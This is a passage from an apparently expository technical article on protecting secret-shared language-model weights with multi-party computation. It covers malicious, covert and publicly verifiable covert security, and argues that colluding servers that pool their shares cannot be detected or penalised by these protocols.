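Much of the extra work goes into comparisons, such as testing whether a number is negative. Each pair of servers carries out part of every comparison, using secret keys that the third server supplies in advance. The pair tests those keys before using them. Since at most one server is corrupt, at least one pair is honest, and a tag check like the one in SPDZ exposes errors in the combined result.

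The table shows the resources needed to run BERT-base on a 128-token text when the servers have a fast connection. The PUMA figures come from published results, not from a new run on the same machines.

| System | Security | Time to answer | Preparation time | Data to answer | Preparation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | Semi-honest | 44 s | none | 10.6 GB | none |
| Mosformer | Semi-honest | 11 s | 64 s | 1.2 GB | 40 GB |
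| Mosformer | Malicious | 26 s | 109 s | 4.6 GB | 67 GB |

Protection against malicious servers made Mosformer's answers about 2.4 times slower and quadrupled the data exchanged while answering. Cheng and colleagues emphasise that the malicious version still answers faster than PUMA, but this is true only if the preparation happens beforehand, since the two stages together take 135 seconds. On a slower connection with a 40-millisecond delay, the answer took almost four minutes and the preparation more than 22. BERT-base is tiny by current standards, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that running modern large language models this way remains impractical.

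The extra overhead of malicious security does not protect a model's owner against pooling. Two of Mosformer's servers can rebuild the weights, just as two of PUMA's can.

### The other servers must not pool either

Even with a corruption bound of one, the protocol's guarantee depends on the other two servers keeping their shares to themselves. Cheng and his co-authors describe those two as semi-honest when they argue that the protocol catches errors, but two semi-honest servers could pool their shares. The wording is probably just loose, since the stated bound allows only one corrupt server.

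In 2009, Ghodosi and Pieprzyk criticised all existing MPC protocols for assuming that uncorrupted parties were truly honest and not even curious about the others' secrets. They found this unrealistic, because a powerful attacker could bribe or infiltrate some parties just to obtain their information. The protocol can expel parties that send false messages, but not those that follow its instructions.

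Some defences against cheating make pooling easier. In some older protocols, the remaining parties respond to a cheater by reconstructing its shares so that they can finish without it. Suppose five servers hold Shamir shares with a threshold of 3. If they expel one and reconstruct its share, everyone left knows that share, and any two servers can now recover the secret. After a second expulsion, each of the three remaining servers can recover it alone. The protocols' designers could accept this because they assumed those three were honest. Ghodosi and Pieprzyk propose a way to expel cheaters without exposing the secrets of the rest, but it still requires a limit on how many parties are corrupt at any one time, whether they cheat or only watch.

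### Requiring every share

One response is to make the weights unrecoverable without all n shares, as SPDZ does, so that a coalition is harder to form. Suppose each of three operators independently has a 10% chance of agreeing to collude. The chance that at least two agree is 2.8%, but the chance that all three agree is only 0.1%. Real operators are unlikely to be so independent, since one buyer might approach all of them or one government might have power over them all, but each extra operator the coalition needs still makes collusion harder.

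Requiring every share also lets any one server shut down the service by refusing to take part. When most of the servers may be corrupt, no protocol can guarantee that the computation finishes, so SPDZ stops when a check fails. These protocols are also slower. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Private Inference Based on Helper-Assisted Malicious Security Dishonest Majority MPC*, name low efficiency as the main challenge for private inference that must withstand a malicious majority.

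Adding servers used to create especially high overhead for language models, because the traffic for functions such as GeLU grew with the square of the number of servers. In *SMASH*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a system with malicious security in which this traffic grows only in proportion to the number of servers. Their system ran up to 18.9 times faster than earlier ones. If such gains hold for large models, an owner could feasibly spread the shares among more operators.

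None of this helps anyone find out that a coalition has formed, since a successful one leaves no honest server to notice something odd.

The owner can rule out such a coalition by keeping one of the n shares and running one of the servers herself. The other operators could then pool everything they had and still learn nothing about the weights. But she would have to take part in every computation, and in SPDZ each server does somewhat more work than running the same computation unprotected would take, even excluding the preparation. An owner with that much computing power could run the model on her own machines without handing out shares. Joining the computation makes sense mainly if the clients want to hide their prompts from her.

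### Refreshing the shares

An owner can also refresh the shares at regular intervals, as Shamir suggested. She picks a random line through the origin, and each server adds the line's value at its own x to its share. In the earlier Shamir example, the line −12x turns the shares 59, 76 and 93 into 47, 52 and 57.

Old and new shares can't be combined to recover the weight. This stops an intruder who breaks into different servers at different times, but only if each server erases its old share. If servers 1 and 2 both keep theirs, they can still recover the weight years later. They are no longer strictly semi-honest, because they disobeyed the instruction to erase, but they send the same messages as if they had obeyed. Nargis and Hasan, in *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model*, point out that one party can't verify another's erasure, and that complete erasure is sometimes impossible. They consider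 it more realistic to assume that an attacker who takes over a party learns that party's full history. Under that assumption, an intruder who eventually gets into both servers finds the old shares too.

Refreshing the shares more often doesn't stop the servers from pooling them. Sending the 56 GB needed to pool LLaMA-7B takes seven and a half minutes over a one-gigabit connection. Even if the owner refreshes the shares faster than that, both servers can save copies of their files from the same moment and take as long as they like over the transfer.

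Refreshing the shares doesn't help if the servers have already rebuilt the weights. A refresh replaces the old shares of a value, such as 42, with new shares of the same value, which the servers already know.

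## Covert security and what its definition counts as cheating

Protocols with malicious security make successful cheating almost impossible, but they slow down every answer. Covert security, which Aumann and Lindell proposed in 2007 and set out in full in 2010, is faster because it only makes cheating risky.

Aumann and Lindell had in mind companies and institutions that would cheat if nobody noticed, but that want to avoid the embarrassment and bad press of being caught. They think this describes many real situations, including the election of a country club's president. The semi-honest model doesn't cover such parties because it assumes that everyone follows the protocol. The malicious model does, but very few protocols with malicious security were efficient enough to use at the time.

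The deterrence factor ε measures the risk to the cheater. If an adversary's strategy succeeds in cheating with probability p, the honest parties catch it with probability at least ε·p. The bound includes p because an adversary may cheat only occasionally, and the honest parties can catch it only when it does. If it cheats in one run out of 100, ε = 1/2 guarantees on average at least one detection in 200 runs.

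Whether a given ε deters cheating depends on how much a party gains by cheating and how much it loses if caught. Suppose a company gains $1 million each time it cheats and loses $3 million each time the others catch it. On average, it loses $500,000 per attempt if ε = 1/2 but gains $250,000 if ε = 1/4.

The idea of tolerating some cheating as long as someone detects it goes back to *Communication complexity of secure computation (extended abstract)* (Franklin and Yung, 1992). Franklin and Yung called a protocol t-detectable if no coalition of t parties can cheat without the others catching it. Here t is the size of a coalition, not the threshold for recovering a secret. They assumed that most parties were honest, and their definition did not use an ideal model.

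In *Secure Computation with Honest-Looking Parties*, Canetti and Ostrovsky (1999) asked what happens if even the uncorrupted parties break the rules whenever nobody can tell. Earlier work had dealt only with small lapses, such as keeping data that the protocol says to erase, as a server does when it keeps its old share after a refresh. Canetti and Ostrovsky showed that parties can still compute any polynomial function securely, given secure channels and standard cryptographic assumptions.

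Aumann and Lindell considered defining a covert adversary as one whose messages look like an honest party's, but rejected this for two reasons. First, the definition would not cover an adversary that accepts a one-in-a-million risk of discovery, so it would give no protection against one. Second, a difference in behaviour may not show up in a single run. If a party should send a random bit but always sends 1, an honest party could still have sent any particular 1. They therefore require the protocol to specify when honest parties announce that a particular party has cheated, and they place no limits on the adversary's behaviour.

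### Opening all the circuits but one

Their main example is a two-party protocol based on Andrew Yao's garbled circuits. Suppose two servers each hold a share of a model and need to compute an answer from both shares. One server, the builder, writes the computation as a circuit of simple logic operations and replaces the 0 and the 1 on every wire with random keys. Once the other server, the evaluator, has one key for each input wire, it can work through the circuit and read the answer without seeing the intermediate bits.

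The evaluator gets the keys for its own input by oblivious transfer, in which the builder offers two keys and the evaluator receives the one it wants without the builder learning which.

To stop a dishonest builder from encrypting the wrong computation, the protocol uses ℓ copies of the circuit.

1. The evaluator obtains the keys for its own input bits, for all ℓ circuits at once.
2. The builder sends the ℓ garbled circuits, with commitments to the keys for its own input.
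3. The evaluator picks one circuit at random to keep.
4. The builder reveals all the input keys of the other ℓ − 1 circuits. The evaluator decrypts those circuits and checks them.
5. If anything is wrong, the evaluator announces that the builder has cheated. Otherwise the builder opens the commitments that match its input, and the evaluator runs the circuit it kept.

Opening the circuits doesn't reveal the builder's input, since the builder only identifies the keys for that input in the last step. The commitments prevent the builder from preparing one set of keys that decrypts a circuit correctly and another that decrypts it to something else. The evaluator also reports a builder that stops responding when asked to open the circuits. Otherwise, a builder with one bad circuit could claim that its machine had crashed whenever the evaluator asked to inspect that circuit.

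A builder that sends one bad circuit escapes detection only if the evaluator keeps that circuit, which has probability 1/ℓ, so the evaluator catches the builder with probability 1 − 1/ℓ.

The builder can also cheat with the keys, for example by supplying a bad key for the value 0 of the evaluator's first input bit and a good key for the value 1. The evaluator notices nothing if the bit is 1 but may complain if it is 0, and the builder then learns the bit from the complaint.

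To prevent this, the evaluator splits each input bit into m random bits, with an odd number of ones if the original bit is 1 and an even number if it is 0. Any m − 1 of these bits are independent of the original bit, so if the builder spoils keys for fewer than m of them, the chance of picking a bad key doesn't depend on the evaluator's real input. To learn anything from a complaint, the builder has to spoil a key for all m bits.

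In that case, the evaluator avoids the bad keys for the first m − 1 bits only if all of those coin tosses go the builder's way, which has probability 2^(1−m). So it picks up at least one bad key with probability at least 1 − 2^(1−m). It discovers the problem when the builder opens the circuit that the key belongs to, which happens with probability 1 − 1/ℓ. The evaluator makes these choices independently, so the probabilities multiply:

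ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m)).

This is slightly lower than the chance of catching a bad circuit, so it is the deterrence factor for the whole protocol. (The oblivious transfer must have at least the same deterrence factor.)

| Circuits, ℓ | Bits per input bit, m | Deterrence factor, ε |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 · 1/2 = 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 2/3 · 3/4 = 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9/10 · 511/512 ≈ 0.898 |
| 25 | 5 | 24/25 · 15/16 = 0.9 |

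With two circuits, ε can approach 1/2 but never reach it, and getting close takes many oblivious transfers. With three circuits and three bits, ε reaches 1/2 using only three transfers per input bit. In a comparable protocol with malicious security, traffic grew in proportion to a parameter that had to be at least 680, or 160 if an unproved conjecture held. The corresponding parameter here is ℓ, which can be as low as 3 for ε = 1/2.

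Later work reduced the communication needed for high deterrence. *Efficient Two Party and Multi Party Computation against Covert Adversaries*, by Goyal, Mohassel and Smith, gives a two-party protocol in which the builder first sends only a short fingerprint of each circuit. To open a circuit, the builder sends the random seed it used to build that circuit, and the evaluator rebuilds the circuit and compares fingerprints. Extra copies therefore add very little traffic.

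Now suppose the builder privately copies its share of the model to the evaluator. All ten of its circuits are still correct, so the nine it opens pass inspection. Opening circuits tests whether the builder encrypted the right computation. The share is an input to that computation, so copying the share doesn't change the circuit.

### Cheating as something no simulator can reproduce

A covert-secure protocol might still cover pooling if its definition of cheating were broad enough. Aumann and Lindell define successful cheating as achieving something impossible in the ideal model, or equivalently, as behaviour that no simulator can reproduce there. An adversary cheats if it learns more about the honest parties' inputs than the output reveals, but not if it uses pseudorandom numbers where the protocol calls for truly random ones, even though that breaks an instruction.

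The definition therefore doesn't require a cheater to send a false message. Two servers that recover a secret they shouldn't know could count as cheaters even if every message they sent was correct. Whether they do depends on what the ideal model allows them to learn.

When an honest party detects cheating by party i, it outputs the message corrupted_i. A protocol has detection accuracy if, for any two honest parties j and k, the probability that j outputs corrupted_k is negligible. Without this requirement, a party caught cheating could blame a fault in the protocol.

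The weakest of their three definitions, the failed-simulation formulation, requires detection accuracy and an inequality. For every adversary there must be a simulator such that, for every set of corrupt parties, all inputs and every efficient yes-or-no test D,

The failed-simulation definition of covert security requires that Pr[the honest parties all report the same corrupt party] ≥ ε · |Pr[D says yes to the ideal run] − Pr[D says yes to the real run]| − μ, where D is any efficient algorithm that tries to tell the two runs apart, ε is the deterrence factor, and μ is negligible. The required chance of catching a corrupt party therefore depends on how well D can distinguish the runs, and behavior that leaves them indistinguishable does not count as cheating.

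The test D takes as input the outputs of the honest parties and the adversary, and μ is negligible. The difference between the two probabilities measures how badly the simulation fails. If D accepts 30% of ideal runs and 70% of real ones, the difference is 40 percentage points, and with ε = 1/2 the honest parties must report a cheater in at least 20% of real runs. Semi-honest and malicious security require the difference to be negligible, but covert security allows a larger one if the honest parties catch the adversary often enough.

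Aumann and Lindell note that honest parties cannot detect cheating when the corrupted parties behave honestly, because such a detection would contradict detection accuracy. They conclude that the simulator cannot fail against an adversary that looks fully honest, and that security is therefore preserved as long as the cheating goes undetected.

This applies only to protocols that satisfy the definition, so it isn't a general guarantee against servers that pool their shares. If a coalition can behave honestly and still learn something that no simulator can reproduce, the protocol doesn't satisfy the definition for that coalition.

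### Letting the simulator cheat too

A weakness of the failed-simulation formulation is that an adversary may be able to cheat only when an honest party's input makes the risk worthwhile. The garbled-circuit protocol allows this if the evaluator doesn't split its input bits, because a bad key for the value 0 leads to a complaint only if the evaluator's bit is 0. Even without splitting, the protocol satisfies the failed-simulation formulation.

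The explicit-cheat formulation removes the flaw by changing the ideal model. The adversary may now send the trusted party an instruction, cheat_i, in place of the input of a corrupt party i. The trusted party responds by giving the adversary the inputs of all the honest parties. With probability ε it also tells the honest parties that i has cheated. Otherwise the adversary chooses their outputs. The adversary must therefore decide whether to cheat before it learns anything about the honest parties' inputs.

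The simulator has this extra power but is no longer allowed to fail. Its run must be indistinguishable from the real one, including in how often the honest parties report a cheater.

In the strong explicit-cheat formulation, the adversary gets the honest parties' inputs only if the trusted party doesn't report the cheating. In the weaker version, the adversary can get them even when it is caught, which Aumann and Lindell compare to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. The difference matters to the owner of a model, who can't take the weights back from a server that has learned them. When ε = 1, the weaker version still lets a cheater learn the weights, provided the others always catch it, while the strong version is essentially the same as malicious security.

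In the 2007 version of the paper, Aumann and Lindell's garbled-circuit protocol achieved ε = 1/2 with two circuits under the failed-simulation formulation, without splitting the input bits. Splitting each bit in two satisfied the explicit-cheat formulation, but only with ε = 1/4. To achieve ε = 1/2 under the strong formulation, they split each bit into many more pieces.

The formulations also differ in how easily designers can combine protocols, which matters for a language model because its computation consists of many smaller computations. If parties run several covert-secure protocols one after another, the whole sequence is as secure as the protocol with the lowest ε. Designers can also prove a larger protocol secure by treating each smaller one as a trusted party under both explicit-cheat formulations. Aumann and Lindell originally claimed this for all three formulations, but they withdrew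 the claim for failed simulation in the journal version because they could neither prove it nor find a counterexample.

### If the shares are the servers' inputs

Aumann and Lindell don't discuss secret-shared models, so we have to infer what their definitions imply for pooling shares. The answer depends on whose input the weights are.

One description of the system treats each share as the private input of the server that holds it. The owner hands out the shares and leaves before the protocol starts. The servers use their shares and the client's prompt to compute an answer.

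In the earlier Shamir example, servers 1 and 2 hold 59 and 76 as shares of the weight 42. In the ideal model, each server sends its share to the trusted party. An adversary that controls both servers knows both shares and may output anything it can compute from them, including the weight, 2·59 − 76 = 42.

The simulator can do the same, so it reproduces the adversary's output perfectly. The difference on the right-hand side of the inequality is then zero, so pooling isn't cheating under this description and the honest parties don't have to report anyone.

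This holds for every value of ε, for all three formulations, and for malicious security, which uses the same rule about the inputs of corrupt parties. A protocol can therefore be correctly proven secure against any number of corrupt servers even though two of those servers know the owner's weights. The proof shows only that the corrupt servers learn nothing more about the honest parties' inputs than the answers reveal. An owner who reads such a proof should check whether it treats the weights or the shares as the input.

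### If the weights are the owner's input

In the other description, the owner is a party to the protocol and the weights are her input. This matches what an owner wants and is the same ideal model as for PUMA, in which the servers supply nothing and receive nothing.

Suppose servers 1 and 2 in the Shamir example are corrupt. They follow every instruction, pool their shares and output the weight. This now counts as cheating, but the honest parties can't detect it, so the definition can't be satisfied.

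1. In the real run, the coalition always outputs the right weight.
2. In the ideal run, the simulator has to guess. As with PUMA, there is at least one weight that it names with probability at most 1/97.
3. Let the owner hold that weight, and let D say yes if the coalition's output equals it. D says yes to every real run and to at most 1/97 of ideal runs, so the difference is at least 96/97.
4. The inequality now requires the honest parties to report a corrupt server with probability at least ε·96/97 − μ.
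5. If servers 1 and 2 were honest, detection accuracy would allow the others to report them with only negligible probability. By the equal-views argument, pooling changes nothing that the others see, so they report servers 1 and 2 equally rarely when the two have pooled.
6. Therefore ε·96/97 is negligible, and so is ε.

No fixed deterrence factor ε is possible, whether 1/2 or 1/1000. Aumann and Lindell note that the definition requires nothing if ε is zero or negligible.

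Dropping the detection accuracy requirement doesn't help. The protocol could then satisfy the inequality for ε = 1/2 by having everyone accuse server 1 in a random half of runs, but it would accuse server 1 just as often when server 1 is honest.

The argument assumes that the coalition holds at least t valid shares and sends exactly what honest servers would send, and that the honest parties learn nothing from outside the protocol. It also assumes that the owner is honest, so someone is left to report a cheater even if all three servers join the coalition.

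The argument also requires that the coalition's legitimate outputs not determine the weights. Suppose the client joins the coalition and the model multiplies its input by 42. A client who sends 1 gets 42 back, so the simulator can learn the weight from the answer, and the coalition gains nothing by pooling. More generally, let δ be the highest probability that a simulator could produce the weights from the coalition's legitimate inputs and outputs. The difference is then at least 1 − δ, and ε(1 − δ) must be negligible. The argument works as long as δ is clearly below 1.

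For a language model with billions of weights, the answer to one prompt should leave δ close to zero. Many answers can reveal more. Researchers have used them to extract a layer from OpenAI's models, though that is still far from a complete copy.

### Checking the explicit-cheat formulations

The explicit-cheat formulations need a separate check because their simulator can obtain the weight by sending a cheat instruction, then output 42 as the real coalition does. But the trusted party would report the cheating with probability ε, and no such report occurs in the real run.

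The table compares the real run with what a simulator can achieve when ε = 1/2.

| Run | Coalition outputs the right weight | Honest parties report a cheater |
|---|---|---|
| Real run, servers 1 and 2 pool their shares | 100% | almost never |
| Simulator guesses without cheating | at most about 1% | never |
| Simulator always cheats, explicit-cheat formulation | 100% | 50% |
| Simulator always cheats, strong formulation | at most about 50.5% | 50% |

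None of the simulated runs matches the real one, and cheating only some of the time doesn't help. Let q be the probability that the simulator cheats. Without cheating, it outputs the right weight with probability at most 1/97, so under the explicit-cheat formulation its overall success rate is at most q + (1 − q)/97. To match the real coalition, that rate must be almost exactly 1, so q must be too. The honest parties then report a cheater with probability about ε. They almost never do so in the real run, so ε must again be negligible.

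Under the strong formulation, the simulator also has to guess whenever the trusted party reports it. This only makes the real coalition harder to match, so the same conclusion holds.

Aumann and Lindell also prove that a protocol with covert security has semi-honest security, unless ε is negligible or close to it. A coalition of t servers defeats semi-honest security, as the PUMA example showed, so it must defeat covert security as well.

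The 2007 version stated this result for ordinary semi-honest adversaries, but the journal version covers only adversaries that may change their inputs before the protocol starts. In this second description the servers have no inputs to change, so the correction does not affect them. If the client is in the coalition, the simulator could choose a different prompt, but this helps only if some answer reveals the weights.

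### Which coalitions a theorem can cover

The published definitions cover every possible set of corrupt parties. No protocol can meet that standard when the owner wants to keep her weights secret but gives them to servers as shares. So a theorem about such a system has to exclude coalitions of t or more servers. In the example, it can establish covert security only against a single corrupt server.

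Goyal and colleagues seem to have achieved a stronger result, extending covert security to any number of parties with a protocol that remains secure even if most of them collude. The deterrence factor can be 1 − 1/k for a chosen number k, and traffic grows in proportion to k and to the cube of the number of parties.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because their protocol computes on inputs that the parties themselves supply. An owner who wanted this protection would have to supply her weights as her own input and help compute every answer, as she would if she kept one of the shares herself.

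## Publicly verifiable covert security and what a certificate can prove

Covert security lets an honest party catch a cheater but not prove the cheating to anyone else. Suppose a citizen runs a protocol with a large company and catches it cheating. She could have written the incriminating messages herself, so a judge can't tell whether the company cheated or she is lying. Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters* (2012), point out that the company then loses its reputation only with her, which may not be enough to deter it.

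Publicly verifiable covert security adds a certificate, which is evidence of cheating that an outsider can check, drawn from an honest party's view of the protocol. If the owner of a secret-shared model could use one to prove that two servers had pooled their shares, she could sue them or warn other owners.

### Why signing every message is not enough

Certificates need signatures, so each party first registers a public key that others can use to check what it signs. Asharov and Orlandi explain why the parties can't turn every false message into evidence just by signing everything they send.

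A cheater can stop before it signs anything incriminating. In some zero-knowledge proofs, the verifier picks one of two challenges, 0 or 1, and the prover has to answer it. A lying prover can prepare an answer to one challenge but not to both. If it has prepared for 0 and the verifier picks 1, it can stop responding. The verifier will suspect cheating but has no signed message to show a judge, and the prover can claim that the verifier broke off the connection.

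A certificate might also reveal the honest party's secrets. Suppose Alice sends Bob her input, encrypted with her own key, and later sends him a challenge encrypted with the same key. Bob returns an encrypted answer and signs it. If the answer is wrong, Alice can prove this only by publishing her secret key, which lets Bob read her input. She might also frame Bob by finding a different key that decrypts his correct answer to a wrong one.

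### Signed oblivious transfer

Asharov and Orlandi stop a cheater from aborting by making it hand over its answers to every possible challenge before it knows which one the verifier has picked. They do this with signed oblivious transfer. The sender offers two messages, m₀ and m₁, as in ordinary oblivious transfer, and a receiver who picks position b gets m_b along with the sender's signature on (b, m_b).

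In the proof above, the prover puts its answer to challenge 0 in position 0 and its answer to challenge 1 in position 1. If the verifier receives a bad answer, the prover has already signed it. The prover can still refuse to take part, but it must do so before it knows whether the verifier would have caught it.

The signature has to cover the position as well as the message. Otherwise, a lying prover who can answer only challenge 0 could put that answer in both positions. A verifier who picked 1 would know it had received the wrong answer, but a judge would see only a correct answer to challenge 0 with a valid signature.

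The prover must also be unable to sign only the good answer. If each position held a message with its own signature, the prover could leave out the signature on the bad one. Asharov and Orlandi prevent this by using one signature for both positions:

1. The receiver sends a request that combines its choice b with a random number r, which hides the choice.
2. The sender encrypts both messages so that r unlocks only the one in position b. It signs the two encrypted messages together with the request.
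3. The receiver checks the signature. If it is invalid, the receiver stops, whichever position it picked.
4. To convince a judge, the receiver reveals r, which shows what the sender put in position b.

The receiver can't lie about its choice, because lying would require another number that fits the same request but unlocks the other position. Finding one is as hard as computing a discrete logarithm, which the protocol assumes nobody can do efficiently.

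Asharov and Orlandi add public verifiability to Aumann and Lindell's garbled-circuit protocol. Suppose the builder signs and sends three circuits, and circuit 2 is bad. The builder must prepare a package for each circuit the evaluator might keep, and the evaluator receives one of them by signed oblivious transfer.

| Circuit the evaluator keeps | Circuits that the package opens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
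| 1 | 2 and 3 | The evaluator has proof |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | The builder escapes |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | The evaluator has proof |

The evaluator also gets the keys for its own input through signed oblivious transfer, so a bad key leaves evidence too. The deterrence factor is unchanged, and the new protocol is only slightly slower than the original.

### Blame and Judgement

The definition adds two algorithms, Blame and Judgement, to the protocol. When an honest party detects cheating, it runs Blame on its view to produce a certificate. Anyone can then run Judgement on the certificate to get either the identity of a cheater or "none". Judgement requires no interaction with the parties, so the honest party only has to publish the certificate.

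Asharov and Orlandi require three things, where μ is again a negligible probability.

1. Simulatability: the protocol satisfies the strong explicit-cheat formulation of covert security, even though the honest party sends the certificate to the cheater. The simulator has to produce this certificate without knowing the honest party's input, so the certificate can't reveal anything about that input.
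2. Accountability: if an honest party reports that party i has cheated, then Pr[Judgement outputs i] > 1 − μ.
3. Defamation-freeness: for any honest party j and any efficient adversary, Pr[the adversary produces a certificate on which Judgement outputs j] < μ.

Defamation-freeness goes further than detection accuracy, which only limits what honest parties report. It also stops dishonest parties from inventing evidence.

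In the garbled-circuit protocol, Blame can prove that the builder encrypted the wrong computation, opened a commitment to something it doesn't contain, or supplied an input key that doesn't fit its circuit. Each certificate contains signed items that contradict each other, and Judgement repeats the check that the evaluator made. Every signature also covers the names of the parties, the run and the role of the message, so an evaluator can't present honest messages from two different runs as a contradiction.

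Protocols with malicious security also satisfy the definition, with a Judgement algorithm that always outputs "none". Cheating almost never succeeds in these protocols, so there is nobody to convict. An owner therefore can't take the absence of certificates as evidence that the servers have not pooled their shares.

### Opening the randomness of whole runs

Garbled circuits are easy to inspect because the builder makes them before anyone's input is used. Researchers later built compilers that add certificates to many other semi-honest protocols.

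In these compilers, each party must generate its random choices from a seed fixed in advance. Anyone who knows the seed, the party's input and the messages it received can recompute what it should have sent. Suppose the servers run the earlier PUMA multiplication as a test, with invented numbers in place of the real weights. If Server 2 should send 82 but signs 83, the signed message and the opened seeds show that it cheated.

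The parties run k copies of the protocol, open the seeds of all but one and use the result of the remaining copy. If a party cheats in a single copy, the others catch it with probability 1 − 1/k, as with garbled circuits. Opening a copy would reveal any private inputs it contained, so the compilers mostly apply to preparation work, such as making the random numbers that SPDZ uses up in each multiplication. The parties then supply their inputs in a protocol with malicious security.

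Here too, a cheater might stop responding when it learns which copies the others want to open. In *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability* (2020), Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin let each party use oblivious transfer to fetch the seeds for the copies it wants to check. Both parties sign the records of the transfer and the protocol. But the parties choose their copies independently, and at least one copy must remain unchecked, so with two parties each can check fewer than half. With three parties and ten copies, each could check only three, and would catch a cheater with probability 3/10.

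Damgård and his co-authors also have a compiler for protocols with private inputs. Each party splits its input into shares and gives them to several imaginary parties that it runs itself. The other party secretly checks some of these imaginary parties. The check doesn't reveal the input, because recovering it would take all the shares.

*Generic Compiler for Publicly Verifiable Covert Multi-Party Computation* (Faust, Hazay and colleagues, 2021) shows how to catch a cheater with probability 9/10 using ten copies, however many parties there are, because everyone checks the same nine. A time-lock puzzle hides the seeds of those nine copies, and anyone can solve it after a fixed amount of computing time. Solving it requires repeatedly squaring a number modulo the product of two secret primes, which no one knows how to speed up by using more machines. The parties receive the puzzle before they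 learn which copies it opens. If a cheater then walks away, the others solve the puzzle to get the seeds; otherwise nobody has to solve it.

With more than two parties, it is also harder to tell who cheated. Suppose server 1 sends server 2 a false number, and server 2 honestly uses it to compute a message to server 3. That message won't match a correct run, so server 3 might blame server 2. Scholl, Simkin and Siniscalchi (2022), in *Multiparty Computation with Covert Security and Public Verifiability*, found this flaw in the multi-party protocol by Goyal and his co-authors, which could detect cheating but not always identify the cheater. In their own compiler, every party contributes evidence about what it received, and an algorithm uses all of it to work out who cheated first. With three copies, the compiler has a deterrence factor of 2/3 and takes roughly three times as long as the semi-honest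 protocol. Attema, Dunning and colleagues, in *Efficient Compiler to Covert Security with Public Verifiability for Honest Majority MPC*, assume that most parties are honest, and with three servers this assumption already rules out two of them pooling their shares.

More recent work makes detection more efficient or applies it to new tasks. *Zero-Knowledge Protocols with PVC Security* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) converts a common type of zero-knowledge proof into one with certificates, and achieves a deterrence factor of 93.75% with around 20% of the original resources. *Honorific Security* (2025) leaves the checking to an outside arbiter, which makes two-party computation up to 2.37 times faster than the best earlier protocols with covert security and up to 13.3 times faster than those with malicious security. *ECHO* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies covert security to private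 machine learning run by three parties, an arrangement close to the three servers considered here.

### Why pooling produces no certificate

Suppose servers 1 and 2 pool their shares and otherwise follow the protocol. Server 3, the owner and the client combine everything they have seen and run Blame or any other efficient algorithm on it to try to produce a certificate against server 1.

1. If servers 1 and 2 had been honest, defamation-freeness would have applied to both of them. It holds even if everyone else conspires to frame them, so the algorithm would have produced a certificate against server 1 with probability less than μ.
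2. When the two servers pool, they still compute every message and signature as instructed. By the equal-views argument, what the others see has the same distribution as before.
3. The certificate depends only on what the others have seen and on the algorithm's own random choices, and the verdict depends only on the certificate. The probability of convicting server 1 is therefore the same as before:

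Pr[Judgement convicts server 1, if it pooled] = Pr[Judgement convicts server 1, if it did not] < μ.

The same goes for server 2. Looser rules of evidence would convict honest servers just as often.

Opening the seeds doesn't change this, since they produce the same messages whether or not the servers have pooled their shares. In preparation work, the opened copies don't even contain the model's shares.

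Accountability doesn't help the owner either. It applies only once an honest party has reported a cheater, so a protocol can satisfy it without ever proving that anyone pooled shares.

The proof leaves out evidence supplied by a colluder. Server 1 has its own signing key and could sign a confession.

### How large a penalty has to be

Asharov and Orlandi use a simple model to work out when a certificate deters cheating. Alice's utility is Uh if she is honest, Uc if she cheats successfully and Uf if the other party catches her. If she cheats, the protocol catches her with probability ε, so her expected utility is

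ε·Uf + (1 − ε)·Uc.

Honesty is the better choice if Uh is greater than this, which means that

ε > (Uc − Uh)/(Uc − Uf).

Suppose successful cheating is worth 10 to a party, honesty 1 and getting caught −10. To deter her, ε, the probability that cheating is caught, must exceed 9/20 = 0.45. If a certificate would expose her publicly, getting caught might be worth −90, and ε would only have to exceed 9/100 = 0.09.

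A lower ε makes the protocol more efficient. With two garbled circuits, an ε above 0.45 requires the evaluator to split each input bit into at least five random bits, which gives ε ≈ 0.47. An ε above 0.09 requires only two random bits, which give ε = 0.25, so the evaluator needs two oblivious transfers per input bit instead of five. Asharov and Orlandi therefore expect public verifiability to make covert security more efficient in practice, despite the extra signatures.

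The covert security model assumes that detection also matters to the honest party. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2023) emphasise that when cheating goes undetected, the honest party has no guarantee and may lose the secrecy of its entire input. A model's owner would have to accept that risk even with a deterrence factor of 90%.

For pooling, the protocol's chance of detection is zero. If the weights are also worth 10 to Alice, pooling gives her

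0·Uf + 1·10 = 10,

compared with 1 for honesty. No penalty changes this, since the penalty is multiplied by zero.

Evidence from outside the protocol can change it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a leaked email or a copy of the weights on a seized computer exposes her. Pooling is then worth less than honesty only if

0.01·Uf + 0.99·10 < 1,

which requires Uf < −890. The table shows how this limit changes with the chance of exposure.

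| Chance that outside evidence exposes pooling | Utility of getting caught must be below |
|---|---|
| 50% | −8 |
| 10% | −80 |
| 1% | −890 |
| 0.1% | −8,990 |
| 0 | No value is low enough |

The penalty may need to be even larger than these figures, because an operator caught pooling may already have the weights. If they are still worth 10 to her, the penalty must exceed 900 to bring her total below −890, and a small operator might go bankrupt before paying that much.

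The outside evidence must also implicate pooling servers more often than honest ones. Suppose 1% of honest servers were falsely accused and also ended up with −890. Honest servers would then average 0.99·1 − 8.9 = −7.91, while pooling servers would average 9.9 − 8.9 = 1. Pooling would still be better by 8.91, and a larger penalty would lower both averages by the same amount.

### Deposits and smart contracts

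Public exposure doesn't deter a cheater who can come back under a new name, which is often possible online. *Financially Backed Covert Security* (Faust, Hazay and colleagues, 2022) proposes taking a deposit from every party before the protocol starts. A judge holds the deposits and returns each one at the end unless there is verifiable evidence that the party cheated. The judge can be a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that transfers money according to fixed rules.

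Users pay a fee for every instruction a smart contract executes, so rerunning an entire protocol in one would be far too expensive. Faust and his co-authors reduce the contract's task to recomputing a single message. After every round, each party signs a commitment to its internal state. An accuser submits the cheater's state before the disputed message and the messages the cheater had just received, and the contract computes what the cheater should have sent.

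In some versions the parties have no shared record of the messages. The accuser and the accused then search for the first message they disagree about, halving the range at each step. For a million messages, this takes about 20 steps. In a test with three parties on the Ethereum blockchain, a run without cheating used 533,000 gas, the unit Ethereum uses to charge for computation.

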